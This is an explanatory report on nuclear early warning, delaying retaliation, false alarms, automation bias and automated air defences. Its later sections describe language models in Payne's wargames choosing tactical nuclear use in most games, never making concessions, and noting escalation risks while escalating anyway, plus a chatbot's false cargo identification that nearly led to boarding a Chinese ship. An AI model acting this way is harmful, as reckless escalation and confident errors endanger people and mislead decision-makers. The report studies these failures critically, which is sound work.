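| Indian missile, 2022 | Under seven minutes to intercept, days to decide on retaliation | A single missile that could not disable Pakistan's forces |

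In all three cases, leaders could wait without losing their ability to respond. None of them had received a warning of incoming nuclear missiles, so these cases provide little evidence about what a president with seven minutes to decide would do. They also don't prove that the pauses prevented a war, since nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

### Tools that create time

A letter that Khrushchev sent on 26 October 1962 took most of the day to reach Washington. The two governments set up the hotline the following year. It carries written messages rather than speech, so translators have an exact text to work from. A Pentagon paper from the 1970s, published by the National Security Archive, describes it as the fastest direct link between the two leaders in an emergency. But officials still have to write, translate and read each message, which would be very difficult within seven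 minutes, so the hotline is more useful before a launch or after an accident.

The US-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971 requires each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. The two governments signed a protocol on these urgent messages in 1976, and the National Security Archive made it public in *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

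Launch notifications save time because the other country knows about a missile before detecting it. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement required them only for missiles that would fly beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. It probably did not cover the Soviet missiles that caused the alarm of March 1980, because they came down in Kamchatka, within Soviet territory. In 1988, the two countries agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch and to specify the launch and impact areas.

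These notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1988. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, acknowledge that the centres' effect on risk is hard to measure, but argue that regular messages keep a channel open when other contacts are scarce, and that either country can also use that channel to send an unplanned message in a crisis.

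In 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a joint warning centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches, but it never opened. The two countries had briefly tried the idea a few months earlier, when Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado in case the change of date to 2000 disrupted warning computers. A permanent centre could have helped to explain an event such as the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. It would have been less useful if Russia suspected an American attack, because Russian officers would have had to trust American data.

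The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has proposed CATALINK, a crisis communications system that could withstand disruption and serve countries around the world. The institute's website, which carries *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026), still listed CATALINK among its projects in September 2026.

| Tool | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| US-Russian hotline | In place, as far as public evidence shows |
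| 1971 agreement and 1976 protocol | No expiry date, but little public evidence of use |
| Launch notifications | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue them; their status in 2026 is unclear |
| Risk reduction centres | In place, but without the New START messages |
| Joint warning centre in Moscow | Never opened |
| CATALINK | A proposal, not a working link between governments |
| India-Pakistan military hotline | In place |

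The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that no formal treaty created the hotline and risk reduction centres, so the end of New START did not automatically close them. As the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries also agreed to restart military communications, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications*. However, a working link helps in a crisis only if somebody answers.

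### When a pause can backfire

An attacker may use a pause to prepare. If Perroots had been wrong in 1983, armed Soviet aircraft could have destroyed American ones on the ground. The risk of waiting depends on how much of its force a country might lose in the meantime, which is why proposals for delayed nuclear retaliation rely on submarines. Officials can also use the pause to gather intelligence or move leaders to safety, although even moving leaders may alarm the other side.

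A delay between agreeing to a pause and starting it can create a rush to attack first. In one of two crisis simulations that Wheeler and colleagues ran, the teams discussed announcing a ceasefire in the next round, but before that round began, each attacked the other's oil refineries. A pause that starts immediately, even if it covers only the most dangerous weapons, would leave less time for such attacks.

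A state that stays silent during a pause can look guilty. *Playing with Fire* (The Caravan, 2022) reports, citing a congressional staffer, that after India's accidental missile launch in 2022, officials at its embassy in Washington dismissed Pakistan's account as a fabrication. The remedy is to send a short message before the investigation is complete. India could have told Pakistan within minutes that the launch was unintended and that it was shutting down its other missiles, then explained the cause later.

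No existing notification rule clearly covered the accident. Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan must give at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but this was a cruise missile and nobody had planned to launch it. South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia* suggests extending the agreement to cruise missiles. That would help with tests, but covering accidents requires a duty to report them immediately, like the one in the 1971 US-Soviet agreement.

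Leaders may also not believe the message. An Indian inquiry blamed the crew for leaving the missiles connected to the launcher while it was being moved, but Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, argues that the launch was probably deliberate. Khalid Kidwai, who once ran the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, also said it was not an accident, according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*. Kazmi adds that India could mistake Pakistan's restraint for an inability to respond.

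Pakistan could hold back without trusting India because it had its own evidence that something was wrong. Messages are therefore most useful when the recipient can check them. A country that says it has stopped its launchers could keep them where satellites can see them. The country that waits can avoid looking weak by saying publicly that it keeps the option to respond.

### What wargames and experiments show

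The evidence on whether delay reduces escalation is thin. The simulations by Wheeler and colleagues, held in Bahrain in February 2026, are the most relevant because the players were Indian and Pakistani. The crisis was between two fictional countries: Yellow, which resembled India, and Purple, which resembled Pakistan. Each team had eight roles and could take up to six actions in each of four rounds, without knowing which round would be the last. The organisers ruled out accidents and any significant intervention by other countries.

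In the first simulation, Indians played Yellow and Pakistanis played Purple. Yellow called early to say that it had not meant to harm the Purple state, but Purple replied that it would restore its sovereignty "come what may" and struck a military base. By the last round, Purple was no longer answering the phone. Yellow responded by partially mobilising its forces, and there was no ceasefire.

The players exchanged roles for the second simulation. The teams spoke on the hotline in every round, yet the escalation was more intense, and Purple deployed tactical nuclear weapons. The teams agreed to a ceasefire in the last round, which Wheeler and colleagues attribute partly to a shared fear of losing control. The organisers had hoped that playing the other country might increase the players' empathy, but it did not, and it seemed to reinforce their hostile assumptions.

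These results show that talking does not reliably calm a crisis, especially if attacks continue during the talks. But there were only two simulations, and they differed in both the players' roles and the amount of communication. Neither tested whether a longer pause would have changed the outcome.

Payne compared crises with and without deadlines, but the players were AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, nine open-ended and 12 with a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline. It was also much more willing to use nuclear weapons when there was a deadline. Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent in open-ended games to 33 percent in games with a deadline.

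This is better evidence about incentives than about stress. A deadline in the story gave a losing player a reason to escalate before time ran out, but it did not reproduce what a frightened person experiences when hurried. The scenarios also varied in other ways. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players in a simulated border crisis repeatedly found ways to avoid war, even after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. The design of the game can therefore greatly affect the result.

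Larger studies of people have addressed different questions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study how new technologies affect nuclear stability. In 2021, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt put Princeton students and Washington policy professionals through a nuclear crisis in virtual reality. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they wanted to learn which retaliatory options people consider valid and what information and advice matter to them.

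Other experiments suggest a simple way to make waiting easier. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but that most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. Military planners could put "wait for more information" beside the strike options in the president's handbook. The experiments did not test whether this would influence a real president.

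Researchers could test delay directly by simulating the same crisis many times and randomly giving some teams a compulsory pause after each hostile act. They could tell half of those teams about the pause in advance to see whether they use that knowledge to attack first.

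## Whether AI would reduce false alarms, and whether people would check it

A pause helps only if somebody uses it to find out whether the warning is true. Advocates of AI in early warning hope that software would speed up that work and raise fewer false alarms in the first place. But people may also check a good machine less carefully than a bad one. The number of false warnings that get past the staff each year is

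F = λm

where λ is the number of false alarms a year and m is the share that the staff fail to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new software cuts false alarms from one a year to one every ten years. If the staff used to miss 1 in 100 and now trust the software so much that they miss 1 in 5, a false warning would get past them every 50 years instead of every 100.

### What detection software does

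A detector scores how closely sensor readings resemble those from a missile, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Machine-learning software learns how to score readings from examples of missiles and other objects. Agahi describes a program that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to examine.

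Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one picture. When a satellite detects a plume, a fusion program can calculate where the missile should be a few minutes later and check whether a radar has a track there. A matching track makes the warning more likely to be real. The warning is less likely to be real if the radar has a clear view of the right place and detects nothing. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology that would link satellite, radar and intelligence data in ways analysts might miss. Agahi adds that AI could look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

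Such software would have helped with only some of the false alarms of 1979 to 1983. Better recognition of odd lighting might have prevented Petrov's alarm, as might better recognition of falling debris the one at Mount Hebo, if debris was the cause. But the missiles near the Kuril Islands were real, so a program that correctly identified them would still have reported them. The errors of November 1979 and June 1980 arose in the equipment that processed and sent the sensors' data, so to catch them, a program would have had to monitor that equipment too.

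### No attack to learn from

Developers have plenty of data on missile launches, because armies test missiles and fire them in regional wars. They can use it to train a program to tell a missile from a sunlit cloud. They have no data from a mass nuclear attack, so they have to simulate one to train a program to recognise it.

The designers of a simulation have to guess how an enemy would time the launches, what decoys and jamming it would use, and how the sensors would perform with hundreds of missiles in the air. An enemy hoping for surprise would try to do something the designers did not expect. A program trained on simulated attacks would also readily mistake a simulated attack for a real one, which would have been a serious weakness on 9 November 1979, when exercise data reached the live screens.

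The same shortage limits testing. If a system completes n independent trials without an error, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a detector raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, they would need to run it for 30,000 attack-free days, or about 82 years, without a false alarm. They can save time by replaying old recordings, but those come from older sensors and may not represent what new ones will pick up. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1 attack in 1,000, they would need to test it on 3,000 real attacks without a miss.

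### Why most alarms would still be false

Even a detector that met both standards would raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and that the detector catches 99.9 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 10,000. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, it would probably detect the one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was real would therefore be about 1 percent.

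Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

odds after the alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm during an attack / chance of an alarm on a quiet day)

The odds of a real attack before the alarm are one to a million. The fraction is 0.999 / 0.0001, or about 10,000, so the alarm raises the odds to about one to 100. If a second, equally accurate detector also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise another 10,000-fold, to about 100 to one in favour.

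| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One detector | 1 percent |
| One detector with a tenth as many false alarms | 9 percent |
| One detector with a hundredth as many false alarms | 50 percent |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 99 percent |
| Two detectors, with 1 false alarm in 100 affecting both | 50 percent |
| Two detectors, with 1 false alarm in 10 affecting both | 9 percent |
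| One detector, in a crisis with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each day | 91 percent |

The hypothetical detector raises a false alarm about once in 27 years, much less often than past warning systems did. If it raised false alarms as often as NORAD held threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983, fewer than one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

Adding an independent second detector helps more than making one detector a hundred times less prone to false alarms. But most of the benefit disappears if even 1 percent of false alarms affect both detectors. Fusion software could cause such shared errors because it processes the data from both detectors. A fault in the part that matches plumes with radar tracks might make a glint of sunlight and an unrelated radar echo look like one missile. Staff could notice this more easily if their screens also showed the separate readings.

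Even two independent alarms may not justify an immediate launch. In the earlier example, a president had to be more than 99.9 percent sure of an attack before firing, and two alarms on an ordinary day justify only 99 percent confidence. That confidence would be enough for a delayed order that crews could reliably cancel.

In a crisis, the probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which no sensor can measure. Better detection software would not correct leaders' mistakes about that likelihood. If they believe the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will treat an alarm as 91 percent likely to be real when the true figure is 9 percent.

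Software can also make an alarm look far more certain than it is. Suppose developers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days. The program will then calculate its confidence as if an attack were as likely as a quiet day, and it will display the single alarm in the example as 99.99 percent certain. On an ordinary day, that alarm has only a 1 percent chance of being real. Engineers could adjust the figure if they knew the true odds of an attack, but nobody does. They could instead display how much more likely the readings would be in an attack than on a quiet day, and leave people to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm.

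### How people treat advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to overlook what it has not flagged. Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a program's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both tendencies in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. *International Studies Quarterly* published the final version in 2024.

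Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. In each of the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly or entirely obscured. After answering, they usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

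Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it would have contradicted about half of their first answers. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they must have changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

| Factor | Effect on changing an answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Harder rounds | 3.5 percentage points more often |
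| AI that had finished its testing | 1.7 points more often |
| Each additional correct practice round | 1.1 points less often |
| Background in AI | 20 percent at the lowest level, 25 in the middle, 16 at the highest |

The last row combines knowledge of, experience with and familiarity with AI. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, expecting people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to be overconfident in it, and people with a lot to know its limits. The pattern was strongest for familiarity, where the figures were 19, 29 and 22 percent. However, the estimate at the top of the scale depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the quiz questions on AI correctly.

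These effects are modest, since the factors Horowitz and Kahn measured explained only about 2 percent of the variation in whether people changed their answers. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds gave people both less time and a worse view, and always came last.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement. A better test is whether they could tell good advice from bad. Among people who had done poorly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn found that those with little background in AI were right only about half the time when they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, roughly what they would have achieved by accepting every suggestion. Those with the most background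 were right nearly 70 percent of the time when they did so.

Soldiers may be less susceptible to automation bias than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the US Military Academy with members of the general public, and presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on the bias in a military population. The military group showed less of it and had a more accurate view of what AI can do. The study suggests that training in both decision-making and AI can reduce the risk. It also warns that senior leaders may decide to adopt a flawed system, however careful the individual operators are.

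Evidence from war is less encouraging. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected people to bomb. They did so despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Operators who know a machine's error rate may still approve almost everything if they have no practical way to find the errors.

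### What makes a warning hard to check

Lack of time is the most obvious obstacle. An officer with one minute to assess an alarm can accept or reject it but can hardly investigate it. But the time needed depends on what the officer can see. In November 1979, officers outside NORAD spotted the error within a minute because they received some of the sensor data directly. If a fusion program had combined all the data first, they would have had to ask for the separate readings and wait.

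High stated confidence gives people a reason not to question a system. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the description of the AI made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general, but people with above-average trust were substantially more likely to follow a system described as having finished its testing. Warning staff who had used a program for years without trouble would probably belong to the trusting group. The experiment described the AI only in words, so it does not show how people would react to "99.99 percent" on a screen.

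Confidence in an assessment is hard to challenge when its sources are hidden. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain, or even question, where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its origins. For example, a summary might cite three reports that all rely on the same satellite picture, and a reader who could not see this would mistake one piece of evidence for three.

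Shanahan warns that AI could create false confidence in this way throughout nuclear command and outside it. He wants leaders to examine nuclear systems and also the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that feed into nuclear decisions.

People also cannot check what a program has removed. Software that filters out false tracks will occasionally remove a real missile, and operators who see only the remaining tracks will have no reason to look for it. Engineers could reduce this risk by having a second program, or a person with more time, review a sample of the discarded tracks. That would improve the filter over the years but would be unlikely to help during an attack.

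### The report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) revealed that the report was wrong and that forces had already been preparing to intercept the ship.

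Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

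Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot and that it had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation.

CNN relied on anonymous sources, and not all of them described every part of the story. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage that distinguishes their accounts.

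| Claim | Number of CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Ynet attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, which makes those details look better supported than they are.

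CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not say where it was going. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. Keating notes that the report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. The chatbot may have invented the identification, misread the manifest or connected the ship with unrelated intelligence. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

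The claim about a war is one person's judgement. China might have answered a boarding with a protest instead of force. But the United States could have started an armed confrontation with a nuclear-armed country over cargo that the ship was not carrying.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer. It is a weaker fit for the officials who received the report, because they apparently did not know at first that AI had helped write it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Officials learn to trust that format because people normally check a report before it goes out, but here the second use of AI produced the format without that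 check.

The officials found the mistake, and they had time to do so because a cargo ship moves slowly. During a missile attack, officials would have to find a similar mistake within minutes. A false report of this kind could also affect nuclear warning before any missile appeared. If NORAD still counts strategic intelligence as one of the two signs it needs for high confidence, as Blair described, a false AI-written report that an adversary was preparing to strike could combine with one faulty sensor to produce a high-confidence warning.

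A single incident does not show how often AI makes such mistakes. Nobody has published how many intelligence reports analysts write with AI, how many of those contain errors, or how their error rate compares with that of reports written without AI. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking what the systems produce.

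Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for independent inspectors to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also want to know whether there have been other significant failures that the government has not disclosed. Their letter relies on public reports, so it does not independently confirm CNN's account.

The senators want standards that ensure no intelligence report contains an error generated by AI. No standard could guarantee that, but armed forces could make errors easier to find by requiring analysts to mark each statement that came from AI and link it to the original evidence. With that link, an official could have opened the ship's manifest before aircraft took off.

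Keating says the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, probably resulted from outdated data. After the bombing, Palantir changed Maven, its AI command system, so that it reviews its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch an old map or record if newer information is available, but it is less reliable than an independent check because a system that misreads the evidence once may misread it the same way again.

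### Language models as nuclear leaders

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text from a vast number of examples. A government might eventually ask one for advice in a crisis as well as for facts. In the 21 games described earlier, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, which gives some evidence of what such a model might recommend.

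Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks. The scenarios included a threat to an alliance, a competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers.

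Payne also included accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games.

Payne reports how often each model crossed four nuclear thresholds. Each model took one side of a game 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, and the published percentages match these counts:

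| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Overall, the models crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of 42 cases, or about three quarters. Payne also gives a figure of 95 percent, which is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, not the share with nuclear use.

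According to Payne's main text, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and accidents turned both into all-out war. In some footnotes, however, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. Since the last column includes results caused by accidents, the other columns may too.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Opponents reduced their own escalation after 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks, and after only 18 percent of those that reached tactical use or higher.

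### What the simulations can show about AI advice

These figures do not estimate how likely nuclear war is. No lives were at stake, and every game had a winner, which gave the losing side a reason to gamble. One of the leader descriptions portrayed the leader as unpredictable, which also encouraged some of the behaviour. No group of people played the same games, so the simulations cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

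Other studies found mixed results. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and highly sensitive to how the scenario was worded. But in League and Dawson's border crisis, described earlier, AI players repeatedly avoided war.

Some of Payne's most striking results come from very few games. The difference in GPT-5.2's win rates is based on eight games with a deadline and four without. The difference in nuclear use is sharper, with GPT-5.2 crossing the tactical threshold in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of six without, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

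The models' predictions are more relevant to advice than their wins. In games without a deadline, the predictions were generally accurate. Claude's missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. Near a deadline, some predictions were badly wrong. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war on that turn.

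This weakens the case for Peters's proposal to use AI to estimate how an adversary would react. A model could predict well in ordinary disputes and then fail in a crisis, when the adversary's incentives change. But the opponents in Payne's games were also AI models, so the size of the errors is weak evidence of how well a model would predict a human leader.

The models also described risks without acting on them. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. A president who read that sentence in a briefing might assume that the recommendation already took the risk into account.

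Simulations are best suited to finding faults of this kind before anyone relies on a model's advice. Military staff could give a model the same crisis with and without a deadline, or swap the names of the two countries, and compare the recommendations. A deadline may be a good reason to recommend faster communication or an earlier decision. But if adding a deadline alone makes the model recommend nuclear use, the staff should not consult it about a missile warning.

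## Air and missile defences that fire in seconds

A president who receives a missile warning has minutes to judge it, but the crew of a warship or an air-defence battery may have only seconds. For this reason, armed forces have for decades let some defensive weapons fire without waiting for a person. Their service record includes several disasters.

### How an engagement loop works

Three American systems illustrate the range. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis is the combined radar and weapon-control system on many of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. All three go through roughly the same steps:

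1. Search: a radar sweeps the sky and detects an object.
2. Track: a computer links successive detections into a path with a speed, height and heading.
3. Identify: the computer compares the path with stored profiles of missiles and aircraft. Larger systems also send a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
4. Assign: the computer ranks the threats and matches a weapon to each.
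5. Fire.
6. Assess: the radar checks whether the target is still there, and the system may fire again.

In every mode, the computer can carry out all the steps other than the fifth. The modes differ in what happens at the fifth step if the operator does nothing.

| System | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | The computer recommends a shot and the operator orders it | The system fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless the operator stops it |
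| Aegis | The crew must act before a missile leaves | The system fires at any track that fits rules the captain has switched on |
| Phalanx | The gun follows the target and waits for permission | The gun searches, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself |

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how Aegis crews write rules for engaging targets, called doctrine statements, before a fight. A statement might cover fast, low objects approaching from one direction. The captain can turn it on or off, and a key disables firing altogether.

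A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile skimming five metres above the waves at about 28 km, because the Earth's curve hides it until then. A subsonic missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and a supersonic one at 700 metres a second takes about 39. If the Phalanx gun engages at two kilometres, the subsonic missile is about seven seconds away and the supersonic one about three, so waiting for a person to approve the shot would use up most of the time the gun has to fire.

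A Patriot crew has a little longer. Suppose its radar detects a ballistic missile 100 km away, approaching at two kilometres a second. The crew wants to hit it 20 km out, a point it will reach in 40 seconds. An interceptor averaging one kilometre a second takes 20 seconds to get there, so it must launch by second 20. If the computer takes ten seconds to classify the track, an operator who has to approve the shot has ten seconds left. In automatic mode, the interceptor can launch at second 10, almost as soon as the operator sees the classification. Automatic mode therefore removes time for judgement even when some was available. The operator can still order "hold fire", under which crews destroy interceptors already in flight if they can.

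### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the aircraft's seven-minute flight.

- Minute 0: the Airbus takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also uses, and the ship's radar detects it almost immediately.
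- Within the next few minutes: an operator reports a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The crew begins radio warnings.
- Minute 7: Captain Will Rogers turns the firing key. Two missiles leave the ship and hit the aircraft about eight nautical miles away.

The Aegis radar tracked the airliner correctly and recorded it climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending and speeding up. The inquiry attributed their error to stress and a tendency to fit new data to the attack they already expected. The fighter code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the code reader pointed there after selecting the airliner's track. The ship sent seven of its ten warnings on a military emergency frequency that the airliner could not receive.

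The equipment did contribute. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read changing numbers from a small screen and call them out. But the captain gave the order to fire, with good data in the computer and less than five minutes to decide. Aegis did not choose the target or fire on its own.

The threshold from the earlier discussion of launch policy gives a rough idea of how sure the captain needed to be. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. If C is the 290 people on the airliner and G is 37 sailors saved by stopping a real attack, firing makes sense only above 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89 percent certainty. The calculation counts only lives and ignores a captain's added responsibility for his own crew, but it suggests that a fighter code and a disputed altitude were not enough to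 justify firing.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were broad enough to include an aircraft descending toward the battery.

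Other safeguards failed at the same time. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, probably because of a fault in its equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they thought was self-defence. A person approved this shot too, but the approval added little because the crew had no independent evidence to check the computer against.

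Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready so that the crew could fire if necessary. The crew believed they had only prepared to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched two interceptors once the launchers were ready, without a separate order to shoot.

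A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's way of operating was too automatic for the conditions. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, yet they made up two of the 11 targets counted here. As with missile warning, a low error rate can produce a high share of false targets when real ones are rare, so the remedy depends as much on what other aircraft are flying as on the radar.

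### Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 within minutes of its departure from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had kept its airspace open.

According to the Iranian aviation authority's final report, published in 2021, the crew had moved their short-range missile system and failed to realign it correctly, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The departing airliner therefore seemed to approach from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to the command centre, but the message did not get through. Within about a minute of detecting the aircraft, the operator broke the rules by firing without permission, and fired again about half a minute later.

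The misalignment explains why the radar picture misled the operator, but not why he broke the rule or why airliners were flying through an area where missile crews expected an attack. A Canadian government forensic team concluded in 2021 that the shootdown was not premeditated, but held Iran's senior officials responsible for the conditions that made such an error possible.

| Case | Equipment | People | Procedure |
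|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Correct track, poor display of altitude | Misreported the code and altitude; captain fired | Most warnings on a frequency the airliner could not receive |
| Tornado | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the classification and fired | Broad criteria, missing communications |
| F/A-18 | Showed a missile that did not exist | Made the launchers ready | Automatic mode on when the launchers became ready |
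| Flight 752 | Wrong direction after a faulty alignment | Misidentified the aircraft and fired without permission | Airspace left open to airliners |

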